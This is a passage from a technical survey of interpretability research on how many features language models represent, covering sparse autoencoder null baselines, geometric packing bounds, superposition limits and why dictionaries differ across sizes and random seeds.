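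With a frozen encoder, the firing patterns are random projections. This version keeps about 62% of the advantage in accuracy, and roughly 30% of its latents score above 0.7 on automated scoring. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the accuracy to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. If a score of 0.7 were enough to count a latent as meaningful, a dictionary with random firing patterns would add thousands to the count.

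Fully trained dictionaries usually outperform frozen ones. In 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30, better accuracy in 21 and a better RAVEL score in 20. With only three runs for each version, the comparisons could easily have missed smaller differences. The RAVEL scores at two of the three layers are also hard to interpret. Even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely better than making no edit at all, so a tie with a frozen dictionary is little evidence that the two are equally good.

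One objection is that sparse autoencoders may represent concepts with groups of latents, so tests of single latents underestimate what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the accuracy test with the five best latents for each concept. On layer 12 of Gemma, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.85, still only modestly above the best frozen one at 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Shi and colleagues add that frozen random dictionaries do worse than trained ones at controlling a specific task with a few latents.

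### Latents from untrained models

Another null baseline trains the same kind of autoencoder on an untrained language model. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of language models with published weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the trained models and on three kinds of untrained model. One was the published model before its first training step. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of the two kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

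For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of latents from the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while latents from the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, latents from the untrained versions scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

An untrained network can produce interpretable latents because its input is already structured. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random. Suppose an input x is a weighted sum of sparse features, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. Then

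Wx = W(z1a1 + z2a2 + ... + zMaM) = z1(Wa1) + z2(Wa2) + ... + zM(WaM)

The output is also a weighted sum, with the same activations but new directions Wa1 to WaM. An autoencoder can find these directions even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved this structure and perhaps strengthened it. Giving tokens inconsistent vectors destroys the structure, which explains why the control did so badly.

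The latents from untrained models are therefore real. The random network has a direction for "papers", and a description such as "the word papers" predicts its activations well. But the feature comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. A count of latents with good descriptions includes both features like this and features the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in trained and untrained models. In untrained models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and only these models had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Requiring both a wide spread and a good description would therefore remove many of the latents that an untrained network also has, but it would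 also remove any learned feature that concerns a single word.

### Tests with known answers

Directions can be tested without written descriptions by comparing them with outside records, such as satellite records of fires and crops, or with the state of a game board, which the rules determine exactly. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues examined a language model trained on transcripts of chess games. Karvonen's team picked latents that reliably indicated properties of the board, such as a knight on a certain square, and used them to reconstruct the board in new games. The best dictionary from the trained model scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and the best from a randomly initialised model scored 0.01.

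This difference is much larger than the one Heap and colleagues found for ordinary text. They suggest that concepts in language tend to be rare in the input in a way that matches their meaning, whereas useful chess concepts may not be. A random network can preserve a word's rarity, but it can't compute the knight's position from a list of moves.

The chess study also shows how a property can seem to be represented when it is just easy to guess. In the first layer of the trained model, where probes found little information about the board, the latents still reconstructed the board with a score of 0.52. Most of that score came from pieces that had never left their starting squares, and without those squares it fell to 0.01. Similarly, probes on a random model predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89, because these rights depend heavily on how many moves the players have made.

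Linear probes fitted to labelled boards scored 0.98 on the trained model. The dictionary therefore missed available information, and a board property without a latent may still have a direction.

Board games have known properties but not known directions, so researchers who need known directions have to create the data themselves. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated vectors as sparse sums of them, and trained four types of autoencoder, each with as many latents as there were directions. They counted a direction as recovered if a latent had a cosine of more than 0.8 with it. Three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

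The dictionaries had the right number of latents only because the researchers knew the true number of features, M, and set m to match it. Even then, most of the latents in three of the four dictionaries were wrong. The outcome also depends strongly on the data. According to Shi and colleagues, when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while two other types of dictionary each recovered three of the 3,200. All features in this experiment were independent, which makes it simpler than real text, so good recovery on it would not guarantee good recovery on a language model.

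### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that someone might make about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | Some readout predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the vector | Two features point in opposite directions on one line, and a linear readout explains half the variance of each |
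| 2. Accessible | A stated type of readout recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Linear probes read a chess position with a score of 0.98 |
| 3. Identified | A method recovers the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale | An autoencoder recovers 43% of 3,200 planted directions |
| 4. Replaceable | The model behaves the same when reconstructions replace its vectors | GPT-4 fails this in part, as its predictions get worse |
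| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway | Editing a city's country would have to work through the part of the model that recalls it |
| 6. Explains the computation | The account predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to construct it | An account of how a model matches verbs to subjects correctly predicts its choices after new edits |

The levels are not cumulative. A feature can be accessible even if nobody can identify its direction, and a good reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without matching how the model computes it. Researchers' labels for latents often imply more than their tests support. A good automated score supports a second-level claim, that the description predicts when a readout fires, but a name like "deception feature" implies a claim at the fifth or sixth level.

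The sixth claim is hard to establish even for simple grammar. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Marks and colleagues on how the smallest Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on this task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the sets of latents that the researchers interpreted were smaller, and scored only 0.21 on a measure of how much of the behaviour they preserve. The model also performed much worse when the researchers removed the part of the activations that the dictionaries had failed to reconstruct, so part of the explanation was in a remainder that nobody had interpreted.

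Counting features requires the third claim, identification, because the first two don't separate one feature from the next. If linear readouts recover the amounts of tennis and cooking in a headline, other linear readouts recover every weighted combination of the two, so infinitely many properties would count as accessible. Interventions have the same problem. Adding the tennis and cooking vectors together could make a model write about both, but their sum need not be a third feature.

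Identifying the true directions would settle which ones to count, but an accurate count also requires a complete list. Counting only the features that the model uses requires causal evidence for each one as well. Korznikov and colleagues could check dictionaries against the true directions in their artificial data, but nobody has a list of true directions for a trained language model. A claim to have identified such a model's features therefore rests on assumptions about the data, such as independence for ICA or sparsity for dictionary learning.

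## How many directions a space can hold

Geometry limits how many features a space can hold, regardless of the model, but the limit depends on the requirements placed on the directions. The strictest requirement is that they all be perpendicular to one another, which limits a d-dimensional space to d directions, as in PCA.

### Allowing a small overlap

A space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, and μ is the largest overlap we allow.

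Random directions are good enough for this. In a proof by Garg and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether each coordinate of each vector is 1/√d or −1/√d. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero when d is large. The probability that their overlap exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). M vectors form about M²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds μ is at most M² exp(−dμ²/2). If this is less than 1, the coin tosses sometimes produce a set with no such pair, so a suitable set exists. That is true whenever

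M < exp(dμ²/4)

For d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps up to 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps up to 0.2. Doubling the dimension squares the guaranteed number. The guarantee is crude in smaller spaces. For d = 768 and overlaps up to 0.1, it gives only six directions, although 768 perpendicular ones fit.

Choosing the directions carefully can't improve much on exponential growth. A 2003 theorem by Alon, which Garg and colleagues also use, implies that the exponent is at most of order dμ² log(1/μ).

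### The Welch bound

We can also fix M and work out how much overlap is unavoidable. According to the Welch bound, any M unit vectors in d dimensions, with M larger than d, include a pair whose overlap is at least

√[ (M − d) / (d(M − 1)) ]

The proof starts with a table of the inner products of the M vectors with each other. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to M. The eigenvalues of the table (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes) also add up to M, and at most d of them differ from zero because the vectors have only d dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least M²/d, the value it takes when d of them equal M/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of the table. Subtracting the M ones on the diagonal leaves at least M²/d − M for the squares of the other M(M − 1) entries, so those squares average at least (M − d)/(d(M − 1)),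 and at least one pair of vectors must have a squared inner product that large.

For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, which is exactly the overlap of the three headline topics at 120 degrees. No other arrangement of three directions would do better. For a dictionary of M = 16,384 directions in d = 768 dimensions, it is

√[ 15,616 / (768 × 16,383) ] ≈ 0.035

The bound hardly changes as M grows further. It rises only to 1/√768, or about 0.036, as M goes to infinity, so it doesn't help limit M.

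It also understates the largest overlaps that occur in practice. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.14 with the closest of 16,383 others. With ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the overlap with the closest one would be only about 0.08, because the larger dimension more than makes up for the larger number of directions.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that a set of directions can come very close to the Welch minimum for average interference without encoding anything. Some researchers have therefore been wrong to read a value near the minimum in a learned dictionary as a sign that training arranges features efficiently. The paper proves that the same minimum applies when each feature has a readout vector separate from its direction, provided the readout responds to its own feature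 with strength 1. With the best such readouts, random directions had between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum squared interference.

All 40 published matrices of directions examined, most of them from sparse autoencoders, scored higher, between 1.0055 and 1.2018. The higher scores mean that some features are harder to isolate from the rest than others. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model scored only 1.0038 to 1.0065 in all ten layers compared, so the unevenness comes mostly from what the model has learned rather than from how the autoencoder was trained.

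### Storing a feature and reading it back

An input usually has several active features, and their interference adds up, so features can be unreadable even if each pair of directions overlaps only slightly. How much the interference matters depends on the readout.

Shi and colleagues work this out for two features at opposite ends of a single line, the case whose packing degree was either 2 or 0. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other and always with strength 1. The stored vector is a single number, h = z1 − z2. A nonlinear readout takes ReLU(h) as the first feature and ReLU(−h) as the second. If only one feature is present, both answers are right. If both are present, h is zero and the readout reports that neither is there, which happens with probability p². It therefore explains a share

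1 − p/(1 − p)

of each feature's variance. The best linear readout always explains half, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature.

| Probability of each feature (p) | ReLU readout | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The features are stored in the same way in every row of the table, so a linear probe can score low even when storage is almost perfect. Sharing the line between the two features also gives a lower expected squared error than reserving it for one, whenever p is below one half. The error is 2p² with sharing, and p for a network that stores only the first feature and always guesses zero for the second.

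An input with both features and an input with neither are stored as zero, so no readout can tell them apart. Any guarantee that features can be recovered must therefore specify which combinations of features can occur.

### One linear readout for every combination

Garg and colleagues set a strict requirement. One fixed set of probe vectors must recover every feature's activation to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features, each with strength between −1 and 1.

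To show that this is possible, they use each feature's own direction as its probe. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then k active features can shift a probe's answer by at most kμ. The error stays within ε if μ = ε/k, and putting this value into the packing formula gives

d > 4k² ln M / ε²

For a fixed k and ε, the number of readable features M still grows exponentially with d. But d must grow with the square of k, so ten times as many active features require a hundred times as many dimensions.

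They also prove that the square is nearly unavoidable. Any linear readout that meets the same demand needs a dimension of at least order

(k² / log k) log(M/k)

The proof can't simply look for feature directions that overlap, because overlapping directions are not always a problem. Suppose we add the same long vector to every feature direction, and another long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the feature directions now point almost the same way, and so do all the probes, yet with suitably small overlaps in the original set the readout still meets the required accuracy. (This trick requires long vectors. If all feature and probe vectors have lengths close to 1, each probe has to point roughly along its feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.)

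The proof therefore uses the response of each probe to each feature. These responses form an M by M table with values close to 1 on the diagonal and a rank of at most d. By Alon's theorem, such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal if d is too small. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of M/(4k + 1) features to show that each group contains an interfering pair, meaning that one feature changes the output of the other's probe by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then shows that some probe must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of them must change the probe's output in the same direction, and an input with only k features from that set active produces an error above ε.

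Adding a threshold or a ReLU after the projection does not change this result, even for features that are only present or absent. Garg and colleagues require success on every input. The ReLU in the two-feature example greatly improved the average score over inputs, but it still failed whenever both features were present, so it would not meet this requirement.

Learned dictionaries do worse than random directions by a related worst-case measure. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to recover with any linear readout and threshold. In all 40 matrices, this number was 4 to 40 lower than with random directions.

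### Sparse recovery

Nonlinear methods can get by with far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing is the study of how to reconstruct a sparse signal from a small number of measurements, and its classical results from the mid-2000s apply directly if the directions are known. The readout considers all activations that would produce the given vector exactly, and picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable random directions, it recovers every input with at most k active features exactly, and d only has to be of order

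k log(M/k)

A linear readout measures each feature separately, so any contribution from other features is an error. Sparse recovery instead finds activations that together account for the whole vector. The diet headline's projections were only half the right size, but sparse recovery finds the correct activations if they are constrained to be nonnegative.

The formula can be roughly explained by counting bits. Specifying which k of M features are active takes about k log(M/k) bits, and a coordinate of limited precision can carry only a limited number of bits. But finding the active features then requires a separate search for each input, as with K-SVD.

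### Typical inputs

The factor k² comes from the worst case, where the interference from all k active features on a probe has the same sign and the total grows in proportion to k/√d. If the active features are chosen independently of the directions, positive and negative interference partly cancel, and the total is typically about √(k/d). Keeping that below a fixed error requires a dimension proportional to k rather than k².

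Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that the directions are random, that the vectors contain no noise, and that the set of active features was fixed before anyone drew the directions. The projections then recover all activations to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

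This doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues, because it covers one set of active features at a time, and the same directions may fail for another set.

For features that are either present or absent, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the point at which a readout with a single threshold starts to work. The directions are again random, and so is the set of active features. The projections of the M − k absent features are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of about √(k/d), and the largest of them is about √(2 ln(M − k)) standard deviations above 0. The projections of the k present features are spread around 1, and the smallest is about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below it. A threshold can separate the two groups if these extremes don't meet, which requires

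d > k [ √(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(M − k)) ]²

The next table compares the dimensions for M = 1,000,000. The two linear readout columns come from the guarantees above, so fewer dimensions may be enough. They use ε = 0.5, which is just accurate enough to tell present from absent, and a 99% probability for the fixed set. The last two columns show approximately where recovery starts to work. The sparse recovery column uses 2k ln(M/k), a formula that Li and colleagues quote for typical vectors without negative activations.

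| Active features (k) | Linear readout, every set | Linear readout, one fixed set | Threshold, random set | Sparse recovery, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 | 550 | 230 |
| 30 | 199,000 | 4,600 | 1,900 | 620 |
| 100 | 2,200,000 | 15,300 | 6,900 | 1,800 |

With 100 active features, the requirements differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Which column applies to a language model depends on how often it has to read unusual combinations of features and on how its later layers read them. Some features in real text are correlated, such as "Christmas" and "December", and these can make each other easier to read out. Vompa points out that a model can't rely on this when it reads about "Christmas in July".

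Sparse autoencoders compute their activations with a projection followed by a ReLU or TopK, so they might miss features that only a more elaborate readout can recover. To test this, Vompa replaced Qwen3-4B's activations with reconstructions from dictionaries that allow 32 active latents. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.10 with an ordinary TopK autoencoder, but by only 0.04 with an encoder that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution, much as K-SVD does. Another iterative method, which adjusts all activations together, did slightly worse than TopK after 16 rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong activations in language models, which one-at-a-time subtraction handles well. The encoder therefore matters, but these results are weak evidence that the model stores features too densely for a linear readout.

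### Computing with overlapping features

A model also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, and this imposes a much tighter limit than storage does. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network that receives yes-or-no features in superposition and must output new ones, also in superposition. Each new feature is true when two particular input features are both true. The paper proves that a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers can compute at most order n²/log n such features, whereas the number it can store is exponential in n.

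The limit comes from counting parameters. A list of M output features can be ordered in M! ways, and a network that can be set up to produce any of these lists needs a different parameter setting for each, which takes about M log M bits to specify. A few n by n matrices, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, hold only about n² bits, so M can be at most about n²/log n, up to a constant factor. Allowing the network to make some mistakes changes only that factor. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes M features without error using about √M log M neurons, so the limit is nearly tight. For n = 4,096, n²/log n is about 2 million, ignoring the constant factor.

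A limit of this size looks more useful for estimating M than an astronomically large one. But it applies to a network whose parameters can be set to produce any list in the family, while a trained layer computes one particular list. Shi and colleagues stress this difference and describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that exceeds the limit for one specific list. It computes all pairwise combinations of M features, about M²/2 outputs, with a number of neurons that grows only as √M, apart from logarithmic factors. The limit also covers only the features that a layer itself computes, and a layer can pass on many others from earlier layers.

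Reading out combinations of features directly also takes more dimensions. Li and colleagues calculate that with 32 features active out of about a million, a threshold readout needs roughly 5,500 dimensions to detect every pair of active features correctly, compared with 2,000 to detect the features one by one. Garg and colleagues note that a network layer amounts to as many linear probes as it has neurons. The next layer therefore can't apply a million probes at once, and most stored features can reach it only in combination with others.

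### Why none of these limits gives M

The results of all these formulas depend extremely strongly on k. The next table shows roughly how many random directions a space with d = 4,096 could hold, found by rearranging the last two formulas.

| Active features (k) | Readable with a threshold | Recoverable with sparse recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 × 10²² | 9 × 10³⁶ |
| 50 | 300 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
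| 75 | 20,000 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 390 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |

When the number of active features, k, rises from 50 to 100, the limit on random directions for a threshold readout falls from 300 million to 390. The space can hold 4,096 perpendicular directions, so a model with 100 active features would do better to use those than random ones. Lowering the tolerated error, ε, also reduces the limit sharply. In Vompa's guarantee, halving ε divides the exponent that determines M by four.

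Nobody knows k or the allowable error for a trained language model. Reported values of k are properties of dictionaries, and they depend on the sparsity limit or penalty the researchers chose. The relevant error is the amount the model's later layers can tolerate, which may differ between features. Vompa acknowledges that we don't know how much language models use linear accessibility, if at all.

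The assumption that directions are random is also doubtful, given how unevenly learned dictionaries are arranged. The formulas therefore show that a few thousand dimensions could hold millions of features, but not that any model holds that many. Better measurements of k would narrow the range, but counting the features active on an input requires first knowing what the model's features are.

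## Why dictionaries of different size or seed disagree

In experiments, training a dictionary again from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, usually changes the latents themselves and not just their order. Training a larger dictionary usually changes some of the smaller one's latents as well as adding new ones. If dictionaries simply listed a model's features, a new seed would only reorder the latents, and a larger dictionary would only add those that the smaller one had missed.

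### Splitting and absorption

Base64 is a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64 text. In a larger dictionary for the same model, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ASCII, the standard code for English characters. This replacement of one latent by several is called feature splitting, and here it would raise a count of the model's base64 features from one to three even though the model had not changed.

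In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that fit it because a more specific latent fires instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives an example, based on work by Chanin and colleagues, of a dictionary with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Only the second latent fires on "short", even though the word starts with S. The general latent's top examples are all words that start with S, so they don't reveal the exception. An auditor who monitors a latent for deception could likewise miss any kind of deception that has its own latent.

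### Why sparsity rewards narrow latents

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are features of a model with perpendicular directions, and a text about labradors has both at strength 1. Its vector is the sum of the two directions, with length √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds this vector using two active latents with a total activation of 2. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the vector alone, with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined latent incurs a smaller penalty on activations, and under TopK it allows another latent to be active.

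The dog latent still fires on texts about other dogs, so it now means "dog, but not labrador", which is called absorption. If the dictionary is large enough to give every breed a combined latent, the general latent is no longer needed, which is called splitting. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

The paper derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy when training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and activations can't be negative. Take two latents with activations z1 and z2 and an angle θ between their directions, and define

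u = (z2 − average of z2) / average of z2

so that u is −1 whenever the second latent is off. The condition is that −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of u on the inputs where the first latent is off.

Independent features satisfy the condition. If tennis and cooking each appear in 10% of headlines with strength 1, then among the headlines without tennis, u for cooking is sometimes −1 and sometimes 9. Every possible value of −cos θ lies between these, so the two latents can have any angle between them. For dogs and labradors, however, u is always −1 when the dog latent is off, because the labrador latent is then off too. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a separate latent that fires only when another one does. Because this follows from the training objective, a missing general latent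 is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. He found no violations on the kind of web text the autoencoder was trained on, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loanwords rarely fires on English text, but it fires widely on French Wikipedia, including everywhere that a latent for words like "as" fires. So whether one latent fires only where another does depends on the text, and an autoencoder trained on French would probably divide the same model's activations differently.

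In this theory, an optimal dictionary with unlimited latents can keep splitting them until each input has its own. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same input, a new latent pointing exactly along that input's vector could rebuild it with a lower loss. The only exceptions are inputs that lie in the same direction from the dictionary's constant vector, which can share a latent, and inputs so close to that vector that they need none. The number of latents would then depend on the variety of the inputs rather than the number of features. Real dictionaries are much too small to reach this limit, and the proof assumes a method that finds the best activations for every input, which an encoder doesn't do.

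The ban on negative activations also affects the count, because it can make one property take up two latents instead of one. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell shows that when the penalty is small, an optimal dictionary uses one latent if the property is absent more than half the time, and two latents with opposite directions if it is present more often. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found such opposite pairs among the most frequently active latents for Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when they allowed negative activations.

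### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries merely split the latents of smaller ones. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features are indivisible. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from one to another, which they call stitching.

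If adding a latent from the larger dictionary improves the smaller one's reconstructions, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If it makes them worse, the smaller dictionary probably already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead classed a latent as novel if its cosine with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They chose this threshold because latents below it tended to improve the reconstruction.

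Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Where this latent fires, the average error is 3.29 for the smaller dictionary and 2.52 for the larger one. Elsewhere the gap is narrower, with errors of 2.70 and 2.23. So the smaller dictionary partly misses the phrase, rather than just describing it in broader terms.

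None of the eight dictionaries appears to be complete, because the error was still falling at the largest size. It was 2.72 with 768 latents, 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. The number of novel latents is less certain because it depends on the threshold. For two published dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to separate helpful latents from redundant ones.

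Each remaining latent in a larger dictionary resembles at least one latent in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues linked every pair whose cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced each connected group of latents from the smaller dictionary with its counterpart from the larger one. If larger dictionaries only split latents, each group would contain a single latent from the smaller dictionary. Some groups contained several, so latents must also combine.

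They illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. The nine are sparser but contain no new information. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the same change would turn 200 latents into 10,000.

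### Breaking latents into parts

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the first one's GPT-2 dictionary, instead of on the model's activations. The second autoencoder had to rebuild each one from about four directions in a new dictionary of 2,304.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The Android operating system latent broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries, as one would expect if larger dictionaries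 contain combinations of the latents in smaller ones.

This is good evidence that the directions of a large dictionary share structure, but weaker evidence that the latents are just combinations of parts. The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the directions, and related features may have overlapping directions without being made of one another. In Prieto and colleagues' network, related words formed clusters even though each word was a separate feature, so a second autoencoder would probably find shared parts there too. The Einstein latent could therefore be a separate feature of GPT-2 whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany.

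Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their largest dictionary was hundreds of times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, so we can't tell from their results whether general features that disappear when they split return in much larger dictionaries.

### Changing only the random seed

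Dictionaries of the same size can also differ because of their seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Because latents have no fixed order, they matched them across each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors that determine when latents fire. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

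With 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M, only 42% were shared. With about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost never close enough to pass this test, so the shared latents are a real regularity.

Merging the two Pythia dictionaries and removing the duplicates would give nearly 52,000 latents, compared with the 32,768 in each, whereas Arora and colleagues' dictionaries of word vectors hardly grew when merged. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine dictionaries with different seeds. On average, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight, or roughly 103,000 latents in total. This proportion fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

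Some unshared latents are meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.1. On average, latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better descriptions, but any single dictionary lacks many latents that would pass a test of meaning.

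Other studies found much more agreement between seeds:

| Source | Model | Latents | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | equal in both dictionaries | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues (below) | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Only Paulo and Belrose required both the encoders and the directions to match. Leask and colleagues used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with a penalty than with TopK. They also found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training.

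### What the unstable latents have in common

The 75% figure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

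Stable latents tended to respond to phrases (such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose), grammatical roles or broader topics. Unstable ones often responded to fragments like "Tro" at the start of a word, and were active less than half as often as stable ones. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. Counting unstable latents therefore overstates how much they add to what a dictionary explains about the model.

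One possible cause is the rotation problem described earlier, confined to part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, with eight features active at a time. Latents for the 80 directions outside the plane reappeared with nearly every seed. The plane itself was reproducible, but each run divided it differently, so latents for the 20 directions in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

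Similarly, the subspace that GPT-2's unstable latents span in one dictionary accounts well for the unstable latents in others. But this subspace is large. By a measure of effective dimension, unstable latents occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. The artificial plane occupied 2 of 32. The artificial data show that crowding can produce instability, but the researchers say they have not shown that it produces all of the instability in GPT-2.

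For a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had automated descriptions with high scores. Requiring a latent to recur is therefore a useful addition to the tests of meaning, but it doesn't give a fixed count, because the number of stable latents depends on the training method. Each dictionary below has 16,384 latents for the same layer of GPT-2.

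| Method | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

Counting only stable latents would give about 13,300 features with the penalty and about 8,200 with TopK and k = 80.

### The wrong number of active latents

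In the TopK rows, raising k improves the reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. A small example shows why k has both effects. Suppose tennis and cooking have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and equal numbers of headlines are about tennis only, cooking only, and both. With two latents and k = 2, a dictionary of the two topic directions reconstructs every headline's embedding exactly.

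With k = 1, those directions leave a squared error of 1 on the mixed headline. The best dictionary keeps one latent on cooking and rotates the tennis latent 32 degrees towards cooking, which reduces the total error over the three kinds of headline to 0.38. The rotated latent has a cosine of 0.85 with tennis and 0.53 with cooking, so it mixes the two features. The mirrored dictionary, with a pure tennis latent and a mixed cooking latent, has the same error, so the seed would determine which topic gets the pure latent.

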